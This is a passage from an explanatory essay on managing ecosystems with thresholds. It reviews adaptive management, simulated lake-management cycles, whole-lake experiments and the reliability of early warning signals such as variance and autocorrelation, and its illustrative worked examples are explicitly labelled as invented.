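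Ten years later, Walters reviewed the record again in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007). Most of the more than 100 attempts by then had never produced an experiment, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. He now traced most failures to a lack of money and staff for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of organising a new programme. A legal duty to adapt does not solve these problems. In a later comment, *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters described California's network of marine protected areas, for which the law required an adaptive approach. Many groups helped to choose the sites, but few showed much interest in the monitoring needed to learn which sites worked.

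These counts come from Walters, an advocate of adaptive management, and the 1997 sample consisted of projects he had worked on. He judged programmes mostly by whether they ran an experiment, but a fishery could recover without one or collapse despite a well-designed one. *Adaptive management of biological systems*, a structured literature review, considers results for wildlife instead and concludes that the method has arguably only rarely improved them.

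In 1997 Walters hoped that the well-publicised Grand Canyon flood of 1996 would persuade officials that they had much to gain from dealing openly with uncertainty. The later history of Glen Canyon Dam shows that a programme can also run good experiments for 20 years and then stop acting on the results, a difficulty that his counts don't capture.

### Programmes that knew about a threshold

The most favourable evidence comes from systems in which managers knew or suspected that there was a threshold. *Embracing Thresholds for Better Environmental Management* (Kelly, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) compared 51 such systems, judging success by the condition of the ecosystem. Managers were trying either to avoid crossing a threshold or to recover after crossing one. Those managing small systems did better. Routine monitoring and management based explicitly on the threshold were each associated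 with success, both in avoiding thresholds and in recovering from them.

Kelly and colleagues call this powerful evidence that information about thresholds matters for policy, but it is weaker evidence that the information caused the success. A rich town with one small, well-studied lake can afford to monitor it, is more likely to know its threshold and has fewer polluters to persuade. It might have saved the lake without a stated threshold. Success may also have helped produce the information, since programmes that are going well can more easily keep their funding and monitoring. Where managers "avoided" a threshold, it is hard to know how close the system came to it. Every case also involved an identified threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how to manage a system whose threshold is unknown. To isolate the effect of an explicit threshold, researchers would need to compare similar lakes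 under similar authorities, some with a stated limit and some without.

Other researchers have since repeated the finding in stronger terms. Selkoe, Blenckner and colleagues (2015), in *Principles for managing marine ecosystems prone to tipping points*, several of whom also worked on the comparison, write in their summary that addressing tipping points explicitly "leads to" better results. They held five workshops in 2013 and 2014 with scientists, managers and policymakers, and agreed on seven principles:

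1. Tipping points are possible everywhere.
2. Intense use, or several kinds of use at once, makes them more likely.
3. Changes in early warning indicators may precede them.
4. Crossing one may shift benefits from some groups of people to others.
5. They change the relative costs of acting and not acting.
6. They can supply biologically meaningful targets.
7. Managers often need to adapt in response to monitoring.

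The first has the least support. Selkoe and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis of 736 relationships between pressures and responses in the open sea, more than half of them nonlinear. But a nonlinear response does not necessarily have a threshold, and the Oldenburg group's 36 datasets gave little sign that thresholds are common. The fourth and fifth are more useful because they suggest who will resist early action and why waiting may do more harm than it seems to.

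Selkoe and colleagues derive a plan from these principles in which managers set targets below the threshold, watch for warnings, and spend more on monitoring and protection as the risk of crossing it grows. This would save money while a system is far from its threshold, but managers first have to know that it is far away. If they monitor lightly during that time, they may also lack the records to recognise a change.

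## How learning from a stable system can lead to its collapse

In *Uncertainty and the management of multistate ecosystems*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003) used a simulation to show that a manager can monitor a lake every year, update beliefs by Bayes' rule, choose the policy with the best expected result and still turn the lake green with algae. They called this "an apparently rational route to collapse".

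A simulated manager sets the load, which is the amount of phosphorus that farms and towns may add to a lake each year, and weighs two models of the lake. In one model phosphorus never returns from the mud, and in the other it always does. The simulated lake recycles phosphorus only above a threshold, so neither model is right. The manager learns passively, updating the odds on the two models each year.

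Boettiger (2012), in *robust control uncertainty reading notes*, observes that one model describes the lake near its clear regime and the other near its green regime. No weighted mixture of the two behaves like the lake, so collecting more data cannot give the manager a correct model.

### One cycle, worked through

The economists Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, rebuilt the lake with numbers close to the originals:

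next year's phosphorus = 0.1 × this year's + 0.02 + load + recycling + weather

Recycling is zero below the threshold and 0.2 above it. The weather term has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Each year's payoff is 1.5 × load − (phosphorus)², and the manager discounts future payoffs by 1% a year.

An extra unit of load adds 1.5 to this year's benefit. It reduces next year's by twice the phosphorus level, plus 0.15 because a tenth of the unit remains in the water and the manager has to make room for it. After discounting, the gain equals the loss at a phosphorus level of about 0.68, so the manager aims for that level under either model. To leave room for phosphorus from recycling, the manager lowers the load by 0.2 times the probability they assign to recycling.

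The two models' predictions differ by 0.2. With this much variation from the weather, a measurement that exactly matches one model's prediction multiplies the odds in favour of that model by about 2.7.

The table is an illustration that combines these numbers with the original pair of models, and it does not show a published run. The threshold is 0.70, the manager starts undecided, and the weather is average except for a rise of 0.05 in year 5.

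| Year | Phosphorus | Probability of recycling, after measuring | Load chosen for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 5% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1% | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 3% | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 18% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 62% | 0.46 |
| 13 | just under 0.70 | 97% | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 92% | 0.43 |

Over the first four years, the manager correctly learns that the lake is not recycling phosphorus and raises the load accordingly. This brings the lake to within 0.03 of a threshold that neither model includes. In year 5, a shock about a third the size of the usual variation pushes the lake across the threshold. That year's measurement is still closer to the no-recycling prediction, so the manager becomes more confident that there is no recycling.

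The manager takes another five years to see recycling as more likely than not. The resulting cuts clear the lake, the quiet years resume, and by year 20 the manager's estimated probability of recycling is back to 3%.

This lake recovers easily because it loses nine-tenths of its phosphorus each year. A lake with a large store of phosphorus in its mud might not recover from its first collapse.

Boettiger considers the collapse mathematically unsurprising, given the two models. That is fair, and a manager who had read about lakes would add a model with a threshold. But evidence of where the threshold lies would still be scarce. Bond and Loomis gave their manager two threshold models, one with the threshold at 0.2 and the other at 0.7. Both predict no recycling below 0.2 and recycling above 0.7, so only data from years that begin between those levels can distinguish the models. A manager who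 kept the lake at 0.15 could therefore measure it for a century without learning which model was right.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold model gives each year a 10% chance of a visible disturbance, such as a summer bloom, and a smooth model gives it 1%. A manager who starts at 50% and sees twenty quiet years should now give the threshold model a probability of

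0.9²⁰ / (0.9²⁰ + 0.99²⁰) ≈ 0.13

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the threshold model predicted a 10% chance in each of those years. At a low load, most threshold models would also predict a quiet lake. If the chance was 1% under both models, the probability of the threshold model is still 50% after twenty quiet years.

The manager may also have raised the load because the threshold model had become less probable. If that model gives a 50% chance of disturbance at the new load, the overall chance for the coming year is 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.01, or about 7%, compared with 5.5% at the start. The risk has risen even though the manager has good reason to doubt the threshold more than before.

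Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, found a similar drift in models where whole communities manage a lake. In one model, voters elect a board of "environmentalists" and "individualists" according to how well each side's policy seems to have worked lately. After a long spell of low phosphorus, the board's scientists overestimate how fast the lake can clear pollution, and individualists generally hold many seats just before an outbreak. In another model, people can use old data for free or pay for the latest, and the share who pay is generally falling before an outbreak. Changing the election rules or the price of information changed how often outbreaks occurred but never stopped them.

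A wrong model can also make a manager too cautious, provided that the record includes some bad years, when phosphorus was recycled. A manager who fits a straight-line model to such a record will underestimate how quickly the lake loses phosphorus, and may therefore pollute too little.

Outbreaks also occur when the manager knows everything except next year's weather. In a version of the model with farms, the most profitable policy lets 55% of them use phosphorus-intensive methods, although the green regime becomes possible above 35%. Eventually a large inflow pushes the lake into that regime. A fully informed manager would therefore accept the risk of some of the collapses in these simulations, and better learning would not prevent them.

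### Keeping a system steady

Managers often reduce year-to-year variation deliberately, because farmers, anglers and water companies prefer a predictable supply. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used three established models to examine how this affects a system with a threshold.

The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The lake's clear regime is safe below a yearly load of 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre, and above 1.84 grams the lake settles into a green regime. Between these loads, phosphorus cycles between the mud and the water. The simulated manager runs a sewage plant and makes small, brief changes to the plant's discharge to offset recent shocks. Water quality then varies less over periods shorter than about six years but more over longer ones, and the lake leaves the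 clear regime at a lower average load.

Long swings are more dangerous than short ones because their effects add up. A lake can recover from a single wet year, but when several come in a row, each pushes it closer to collapse.

In the second model, a fishery, the stock collapsed at a lower fishing intensity when the manager evened out the catch from year to year. The smoothing also raised the average catch slightly, which accounts for part of the effect. But the stock also collapsed sooner when the manager smoothed only the environmental shocks and left the fishing rules unchanged.

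In the third example, ranchers steady the supply of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning shrubs. Grass would otherwise decline gradually as the number of cattle rises, but with this smoothing it vanishes at a stocking level the range could have supported. When ranchers instead damp the slow swings and accept larger ones from year to year, grass stays abundant at every stocking level tested.

Under Bode's law, a theorem in control engineering, reducing variation at some frequencies in a linear system must increase it at others. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no equally complete theory covers systems with thresholds, so they base their argument on the three models. Their argument also concerns smoothing variation over a few years while the average pressure stays roughly the same. A manager who instead halves the pressure will probably reduce both the variation and the risk of collapse.

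Smoothing out a system's variation removes the contrasts that managers learn from. Carpenter (2002), in *Ecological Futures*, illustrated this by comparing two models on simulated data for fish populations in 25 lakes, each observed for two years. One model included habitat, such as fallen trees that shelter young fish, and the other left it out. When fish stocks and habitat varied only a little, each model had a probability of about 50%. When a manager had varied both widely, the same number of observations gave the correct model a probability above 99%.

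With the weak data, the catch recommended under both models was too high near the threshold. Averaging the two recommendations, weighted by each model's probability, did not solve this, and its losses were largest where a mistake could collapse the stock.

### Ways of breaking the cycle

Since the cycle runs on uninformative data, the obvious remedy is to experiment. Carpenter (2003), in *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?*, tested this under generous conditions. The manager knows the correct equations for the lake, starts with good estimates of their parameters and can change the load within a year. Carpenter ran each of five strategies 1,000 times:

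- *Trial and error:* the manager nudges the load up or down to keep the phosphorus near an acceptable level. The lake turned green in about 70% of runs.
- *Experiments:* the manager varies the load according to a plan designed to reveal the parameters. This was about as risky.
- *Cautious experiments:* the manager experiments only when the last load and the estimated recycling are low, and otherwise cuts the load to a quarter. The risk was somewhat lower but still high.
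- *A fixed load:* the risk was lower again.
- *A fixed load with cuts:* the manager reduces the load after a high reading. The lake turned green in only about 5% of runs.

Experiments improved the manager's estimates, but almost entirely in the runs where they caused a regime shift. The manager learned very little under the safest strategy. Both that strategy and the sewage plant's smoothing respond to last year's shock, but the cautious manager only cuts the load, whereas the plant sometimes cuts it and sometimes adds to it. This probably explains why the strategy protects the lake and the smoothing endangers it.

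The 1999 paper recommended frequent experiments, but these kept the share of phosphorus-intensive farms moderate and lowered soil phosphorus, so they widened the clear regime while testing it. Bond and Loomis likewise found that the best experiment was sometimes to pollute less than a passive manager would. Such experiments reduce farm income rather than endanger the lake, though they may reveal less about where the threshold is. Carpenter also thought that managers could measure recycling directly at less risk than by varying the load.

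Even well-chosen experiments may bring little benefit. In Bond and Loomis's simulations, active learning beat passive learning in 89% of runs when the threshold was high, but in only 45% when it was low. The average gains were small in both cases. The simulated manager also had an easy task, because the threshold had only two possible values.

A second remedy is a prior that keeps some weight on a threshold no matter how many quiet years pass. In the earlier example, raising the threshold model's starting probability from 50% to 90% leaves it at 57% after twenty quiet years and 17% after forty, so a strong prior by itself only postpones the problem. A fixed minimum probability lasts longer, but it has to apply to the right model. In the worked lake, never letting the probability of recycling fall below 20% would reduce the eventual load by about 6% and the chance of crossing from about 45%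 a year to 34%. A manager who knew that the threshold was at 0.7 would accept a load about 26% smaller and cross in about 9% of years.

Polluters bear that cost every year, even in lakes that have no threshold. They will reasonably ask for evidence that a threshold exists, but a manager who stays well away from it produces hardly any. Carpenter feared that precaution would therefore give way to trial and error.

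People who have lived through a collapse may need less persuading. In a fishery game that Carpenter describes in *Ecological Futures*, a class of students went through a boom and a crash in each of the first two cycles. They then negotiated more cautious limits and tried brief experiments, and by the fourth cycle the swings were modest. But it took two collapses for the students to change their approach, and the fish recovered after each one.

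The best way to avoid this problem is to use evidence from other lakes that have already collapsed. In Carpenter's 2003 simulations, the manager's initial knowledge, which represented a survey of many lakes, largely determined the estimates unless the lake itself shifted. *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes*, the last chapter of the same book, recommends experimenting on a few lakes to find roughly where the thresholds lie and managing the rest cautiously. It warns that models fitted to historical data tend to underestimate the chance of a shift, and that uncertainty is greatest near the threshold even when the data are excellent.

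This approach sacrifices some lakes, and the people who live beside them may not agree to it. It also assumes that the lakes are alike. Of the two nearly identical clear lakes compared earlier, only one could recover through a lower inflow. A manager who applied its history to the other would wrongly expect a lower inflow to restore that lake too.

Some systems have no similar system to compare them with. Carpenter's example is the Atlantic current that carries warm water towards Europe, which melting ice could disrupt. Past disruptions left traces, but researchers have no similar ocean on which to run a trial.

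## Warning signals before a shift and how reliable they are

A manager with no similar lake to learn from can still watch how their own lake recovers from ordinary disturbances. When a storm stirs phosphorus out of the mud, a clear lake gradually loses the excess. This takes longer as the lake nears its threshold, an effect called critical slowing down. Since the mid-2000s, ecologists have tried to use this delay to detect an approaching shift without first finding the threshold.

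### Why recovery slows

In the lake model with b = 0.52, the return rate, r, is the extra loss from one more unit of phosphorus minus the extra recycling:

r = 0.52 − 2x/(1 + x²)²

The return rate, r, measures how quickly phosphorus in the lake returns to its resting level after a small disturbance. At an inflow of 0.03, the resting level is x ≈ 0.066 and r is about 0.39. At an inflow of 0.07, the resting level rises to x ≈ 0.24 and r falls to about 0.10. At the threshold, r is zero and a small excess of phosphorus doesn't decay.

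Researchers can seldom disturb a whole lake just to time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it constantly. As recovery slows, the lake's fluctuations grow, because new shocks arrive before it has recovered from the old ones. Suppose the shocks add σ² to the variance of the phosphorus in each unit of time, while recovery removes 2r times the existing variance. The two balance when

variance = σ²/(2r)

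Cutting the recovery rate r to a quarter of its value quadruples the variance. It also makes each reading more like the one before. A deviation from equilibrium shrinks to e^(−r) of its size in one unit of time, and this fraction is also the correlation between readings one unit apart, called the lag-1 autocorrelation.

| Inflow a | Return rate r | Time to lose half of an excess | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, compared with a = 0.03 |
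|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 7.2 | 0.91 | 4.1 |
| 0.073 | 0.035 | 20 | 0.97 | 11 |

Most of the change in the warning signals comes near the threshold. Raising the inflow from 0.03 to 0.05 takes the lake almost halfway there, but the variance rises by only about 40%. The variance also depends on the weather, so a stormy decade can raise it in a lake that has lost no resilience. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on the size of the shocks, but it rises if wet years start to come in runs.

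### From readings to a signal

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first subtract a smoothed version of the record so that a slow trend isn't mistaken for autocorrelation. They then calculate the variance and autocorrelation in a window covering half of the record, move the window forward by one reading and repeat. Finally, they use Kendall's tau to measure whether each indicator tended to rise. Tau is the share of all pairs of windows in which the indicator rose from the earlier window to the later one, minus the share in which it fell. A tau of 1 means that the indicator rose at every step, and a tau near 0 means it had no trend.

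In a 100-year record, the first window covers years 1 to 50 and the next covers years 2 to 51. They share 49 of their 50 readings, so a single odd year can affect dozens of windows, and an indicator can climb steadily by chance. To allow for this, researchers compare Kendall's tau with values from artificial records that fluctuate in a similar way but do not approach a threshold.

This procedure suits researchers studying a finished record, but managers need an alarm that works as readings arrive. Some methods use a window that grows with each new reading and raise the alarm when an indicator moves far from its earlier values. Another, called quickest detection, compares the lake with an undisturbed one nearby. For all of these methods, someone must choose the smoothing, the window and the alarm level, and different choices can give different results from the same record.

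### Experiments on whole lakes

The best evidence for the signals comes from small lakes that researchers disturbed on purpose. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added largemouth bass to a lake full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. They expected the bass to eat the small fish and reorganise the food web. The lake had 39 adult bass at the start, and the team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. They left a nearby lake, which bass already dominated, unchanged. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll in both lakes every five minutes, and each day the team calculated the statistics for the previous 28 days.

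The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had about 1,280 young bass. The variance of the lake's chlorophyll was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times far above that of the other lake. Its return rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and algae. The signals therefore appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

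A signal that comes a year before a shift ends may still come after the threshold. The young bass were already in the lake in 2009, and nobody knows whether removing bass at the first signal would have stopped the change, since the team had not designed the experiment to test this. The team also pointed out that its conditions were ideal for detection, with slow pressure, frequent sampling and a second lake for comparison.

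In a later experiment, described in *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015) fertilised two Michigan lakes, Peter and Tuesday, with 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day and left neighbouring Paul Lake unfertilised. They counted a signal when the standard deviation or autocorrelation exceeded Paul Lake's by more than two standard deviations. Peter Lake had a bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae, which can be toxic) after 70 days, and both indicators had risen more than 55 days before that. Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown, had no such bloom, and the team counted this as a second correct forecast. But autocorrelation there rose after about 14 days and the standard deviation after 80, so a manager who watched autocorrelation alone would have had a false alarm.

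In 2015, a team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia added nutrients to Peter Lake and stopped once warning indicators passed limits set in advance. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes the experiment, in which a second lake was left unenriched and a third was enriched throughout. *Long-term studies and reproducibility* (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019) gives the dose as 3.0 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre a day, ten times the natural inflow, for 28 days until 30 June. After enrichment stopped, algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH in Peter Lake fell quickly to levels like those in the unenriched lake, while the third lake had a large bloom. Pace told UVA Today, in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

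This is close to what adaptive management requires of a warning, because a measurement passed a preset limit, people acted and the lake recovered. But it isn't clear that they prevented a lasting regime shift. Peter Lake seems to retain little of the phosphorus it receives. Pace and his two co-authors found that spring phosphorus averaged 13.7 milligrams per cubic metre after enriched years and 13.3 after other years. In seven of the nine years when researchers fertilised the lake, algae increased roughly in proportion to the dose, without an obvious threshold. A lake with decades of phosphorus in its mud might have stayed green after the additions stopped.

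The change was visible without subtle statistics. Chlorophyll had averaged 15.6 milligrams per cubic metre by the time the additions ended, compared with 1.7 to 9.7 in most years without fertiliser. The researchers could also stop adding fertiliser overnight. WisContext's *Study Shows Possible Way To Head Off Algal Blooms* (2016) notes that the method may not stop blooms in large lakes with many sources of nutrients, where even a correct warning could come too late to act on. The 2017 study recommends limiting nutrients from the start as the safer policy.

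More experiments have given mixed results. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports six trials of lake enrichment, five of which produced blooms. At least one indicator gave a warning in all but one instance, between 1 and 61 days ahead, and larger blooms had more warnings. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* (Buelo, Pace and colleagues, 2022) found that the standard deviation gave advance warning in most measured variables, but autocorrelation gave little or none. Two measures of patchiness across the lake did no better than autocorrelation. The paper also pooled several experiments and found that standard-deviation alarms were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent in lakes approaching a bloom as in other lakes. Autocorrelation gave no more true alarms than false ones for any variable.

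This doesn't fit the theory well, because slower recovery should raise both indicators. One possible explanation is that fluctuations in algae tend to grow with the amount of algae, whether or not recovery has slowed. That can't fully explain the bass experiment, in which the fluctuations also grew relative to the average.

### Records from ordinary monitoring

Few managers have sensors that report every five minutes or an untouched lake nearby for comparison. Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, tested the signals on long monitoring records from five lakes. They chose lakes with well-documented shifts that ecologists thought they understood. They took 16 series of readings, each ending at an abrupt change, and calculated four indicators for every series: autocorrelation, standard deviation,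 skewness, and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations.

The four indicators, each applied to 16 series, failed in 44% of the 64 cases. At least one moved in the expected direction in 14 of the series, sometimes more than ten years before the shift. If each indicator had risen or fallen at random, independently of the others, at least one would have moved in the expected direction in 15 series. The trend stood out in more than half of the comparisons with artificial records in only three of the 64 cases. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in just five series.

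Gsell and colleagues looked only at records that ended in a shift. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, also included records that did not. Their plankton counts from nine lakes included 44 series that led up to a critical transition (a shift across a bifurcation) and 242 that did not. They chose the smoothing and seasonal adjustment that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that shifted, so the results are roughly a best case.

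On average, the methods were right 51% of the time with monthly data and 49% with yearly data, about the same as chance. The best method, which combined several species and used a growing window, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. The standard moving window, applied to one yearly series at a time, was right only 29% of the time. No single indicator did reliably better than chance both in lakes that shifted and in lakes that didn't.

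Honeybee colonies infested with *Varroa* mites can collapse within a year or two, and earlier researchers suggested using hive temperature to warn of it. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates three criteria for a warning signal that people often confuse. A signal is *plausible* if the system can undergo a kind of shift that critical slowing down should precede. It is *detectable* if the available measurements are good enough to reveal the slowing. It is *useful* if it identifies which colonies will collapse, early enough to help and better than simpler measurements do.

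In three mathematical models of a bee colony, recovery slowed as more foraging bees died. This made slowing recovery a plausible warning signal, but it was barely detectable. In simulated one-year records, neither variance nor autocorrelation gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled. In much longer records, a signal emerged after about 1,600 days, by which time an infested colony would usually be dead.

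Proverbio and colleagues tested how useful the indicators were on temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in 2018 in ten hives in northern Italy, five of which were infested and collapsed and five of which were treated and survived. They scored each indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with the full data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. The average temperature, which falls as a colony weakens, scored 0.57 and 0.66.

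With only five hives in each group, guessing would produce a score between about 0.3 and 0.7 roughly two-thirds of the time, so the data can't show that average temperature is better than variance, or that variance is useless. At the best available alarm level for daily average temperature, the alarm missed two of the five hives that collapsed and sounded for all five that survived. With the full data, it sounded for all ten, though in some of the collapsing hives it came several weeks before the temperature changed sharply. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an inaccurate alert could help a beekeeper if it came a month early, which is reasonable when the response is a cheap check for mites.

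### Why the signals fail

Recovery need not slow before noise-induced or rate-induced tipping, and some bifurcations also lack the usual signals. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model of a three-species food chain in which slightly more variable conditions wipe out the top predator without any earlier change in the variance of the populations. In another model, the prey population becomes steadier as predation approaches the level that will destroy it. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) adds models in which recovery speeds up before a shift. A manager who relied on rising variance would wrongly conclude in these last two cases that the risk of a shift was falling.

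Slowing can also occur without a threshold, as in the lake with b = 0.7. Raising its inflow from 0.03 to about 0.154 cuts the return rate from 0.61 to 0.05, which multiplies the variance by 12 and raises autocorrelation from 0.54 to 0.95. This signal is stronger than the one from the lake with b = 0.52 at an inflow of 0.073, just before it turns green. The warning would still be of some use, since a little more phosphorus would make the water much worse.

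O'Brien and colleagues found that lakes approaching a bifurcation may be in the minority. They examined total phytoplankton (floating algae) and zooplankton in each of nine lakes, and only four of these 18 records met their criteria for a critical transition. Many of the others changed abruptly, but in ways that gave no reason to expect slowing. The classification is a best guess, because hysteresis can be seen only if the pressure eases.

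Even where recovery slows, the record may be too short to reveal it. In the lake with b = 0.52, autocorrelation rises from 0.68 to 0.76 as the inflow goes from 0.03 to 0.05. If readings were one time unit apart, a researcher would need nearly 600 readings at each inflow for that difference to be twice its typical sampling error. Distinguishing 0.68 from 0.91 by the same standard would take about 55 readings at each. The lake records that O'Brien and colleagues used had a median length of 17 years. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that error rates can be severe even under favourable assumptions, though fitting a model of the system can reduce them.

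Warning signals are less reliable when pressure on a system rises quickly or the system responds slowly. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated an overharvested resource and counted how often the indicators rose significantly before it collapsed. The indicators rose in every run when the harvest increased slowly, but in only 60% to 68% of runs when it increased eight times as fast, partly because there were fewer readings before the collapse. With 2,500 readings before each collapse, the detection rate fell from about 95% to about 40% when the system responded at a fifth of the speed. Ice sheets and deep oceans respond slowly, so a few decades of measurements may give little warning of a shift.

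Managers may also be measuring the wrong thing. A lake or a climate has many variables, and slowing may affect only some combination of them. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that a measurement usually mixes the part that is losing stability with other parts that fluctuate as before. If the first contributes 1 unit of variance and the rest contribute 10, quadrupling the first raises the total from 11 to 14, a 27% increase that is easy to miss. The signal becomes obvious only very near the threshold, so its absence doesn't mean the system is safe. Hive temperature has a similar weakness, since it sometimes stayed steady while the colony shrank. Gsell and colleagues concluded that managers need to understand what would cause a shift to choose what to measure, which makes a general-purpose warning much less appealing.

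Most researchers have tested the signals on systems they already knew had collapsed. Such tests can detect missed warnings but not false alarms, so an indicator that always gave a warning would score perfectly. Selecting only collapsed systems can also create a misleading signal. For example, if many lakes stay at the same fixed distance from their thresholds, a few might still turn green after an unlucky run of wet years. Their records would end with several large deviations in the same direction, which raise both variance and autocorrelation. A researcher who studied only those lakes would find a warning before each shift, even though none of the lakes had been losing resilience.

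### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly accurate test can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lakes (5%) will shift in the next ten years, and that a test gives an alarm for 80% of those lakes and 20% of the others. It will give 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 17% of its alarms will be correct. Of the 770 lakes with no alarm, 10 (about 1.3%) will shift.

The alarm still more than triples the estimated risk, but whether that justifies action depends on the costs. Suppose that cutting the phosphorus would certainly prevent the shift. Without the test, a manager who minimises expected cost would make the cut if it cost less than 5% of the damage that a shift would do. That threshold rises to about 17% after an alarm and falls to 1.3% after no alarm. The test therefore changes the decision only when the cut would cost between 1.3% and 17% of the damage.

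A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to about 46%. Variance and autocorrelation calculated from the same readings are not independent, so a second alarm from the same record adds much less. With a 5% base rate and the ratios that Buelo and colleagues found for the standard deviation, an alarm would be right about 12% to 30% of the time. Their experiments had a much higher base rate because they were fertilising the lakes.

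A manager can raise the base rate by applying the test only to lakes that already have heavy phosphorus inflows and a history of trouble. If 30% of those lakes were going to shift, 63% of the same test's alarms would be correct. But 10% of the lakes without an alarm would also shift, so the manager could not assume those lakes were safe.

### Machine learning and simpler measurements

Researchers have also trained neural networks to detect an approaching shift. They simulate many records, some of which lead to a threshold, and train the network to distinguish these from the rest. The network can use patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list these networks among the main recent advances, but they also say that testing the methods on shifts that haven't happened yet is a critical challenge.

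O'Brien and colleagues tested one such network, EWSNet, on their lake records. It was correct about 41% of the time overall, and its results depended heavily on how its developers had scaled the training data. With monthly readings, one version caught 92% of the transitions but gave false alarms in 80% of the other records. If 5% of records contained a transition, about 6% of its alarms would be right. Another version caught 12% of the transitions and gave false alarms in 23% of the other records, so an alarm from it would be slight evidence that no transition was coming.

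O'Brien and colleagues tested EWSNet as a general-purpose tool. Its developers recommend retraining the network on data that resemble the system in question, but O'Brien and colleagues did not, partly because suitable data were hard to generate for each lake. They also ask what the network adds if a manager already has a model good enough to generate such data. Newer networks may well do better than a model from 2023 or earlier, but they would still be limited to records of a few decades at most.

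Simple measurements are strong alternatives to all of these methods. Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, calculated warning statistics for eight US lakes. The statistics detected 86% of blooms when based on estimates of how much the lake's organisms grow and respire, but the main early indicators were water temperature and chlorophyll, which sensors measure directly. A fixed alarm level also detected more blooms than Kendall's tau, gave longer warnings and raised fewer false alarms.

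The lake model gives a similar result for phosphorus. As the inflow goes from 0.03 to 0.07, the standard deviation of phosphorus in the water doubles, while the average rises by a factor of 3.6. Managers usually need fewer readings to estimate an average than a variance, so they would probably notice the change in the average first. But the average would also rise by a factor of 2.6 in the lake with b = 0.7, which has no threshold, so managers can't tell from a rising average whether a shift is coming.

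## Whether a warning leaves enough time to act

Even an accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late. *Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which action can still prevent the shift. Within it, managers have to recognise the signal in their data, agree on a response and change the driver, and the change then has to take effect in the system. A warning can prevent a shift only if

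lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to change the driver + time for the system to respond

The time available to act starts when the signal first appears in the readings, whether or not anyone has noticed it. When researchers prevented the bloom in Peter Lake, all four delays were short because the team was watching for the signal, had already chosen the response and could stop adding fertiliser overnight.

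### The four delays, worked through

The invented lake turns green when the runoff reaches 10 tonnes of phosphorus a year. The runoff is now 8 tonnes and grows by 0.2 tonnes a year, and a warning signal has just appeared. If action must take effect by the time the runoff reaches the threshold, the lead time is ten years. The table gives invented delays for two versions of the lake, one polluted mainly by a sewage plant and the other mainly by farms.

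| Delay, in years | Sewage plant | Farms |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the signal | 3 | 3 |
| Decide what to do | 2 | 2 |
| Change the driver | 1 | 5 |
| Wait for the system to respond | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 7 | 25 |

The manager of the first lake has three years to spare, but the manager of the second is 15 years too late, mostly because soil that has stored fertiliser for decades keeps releasing phosphorus after farmers stop adding it. A perfect indicator would reduce that shortfall by only three years. If the runoff had been growing half as fast, the lead time would be 20 years, still five too few. At the original rate, the signal would have to appear at 5 tonnes, halfway to the threshold, to leave the 25 years needed.

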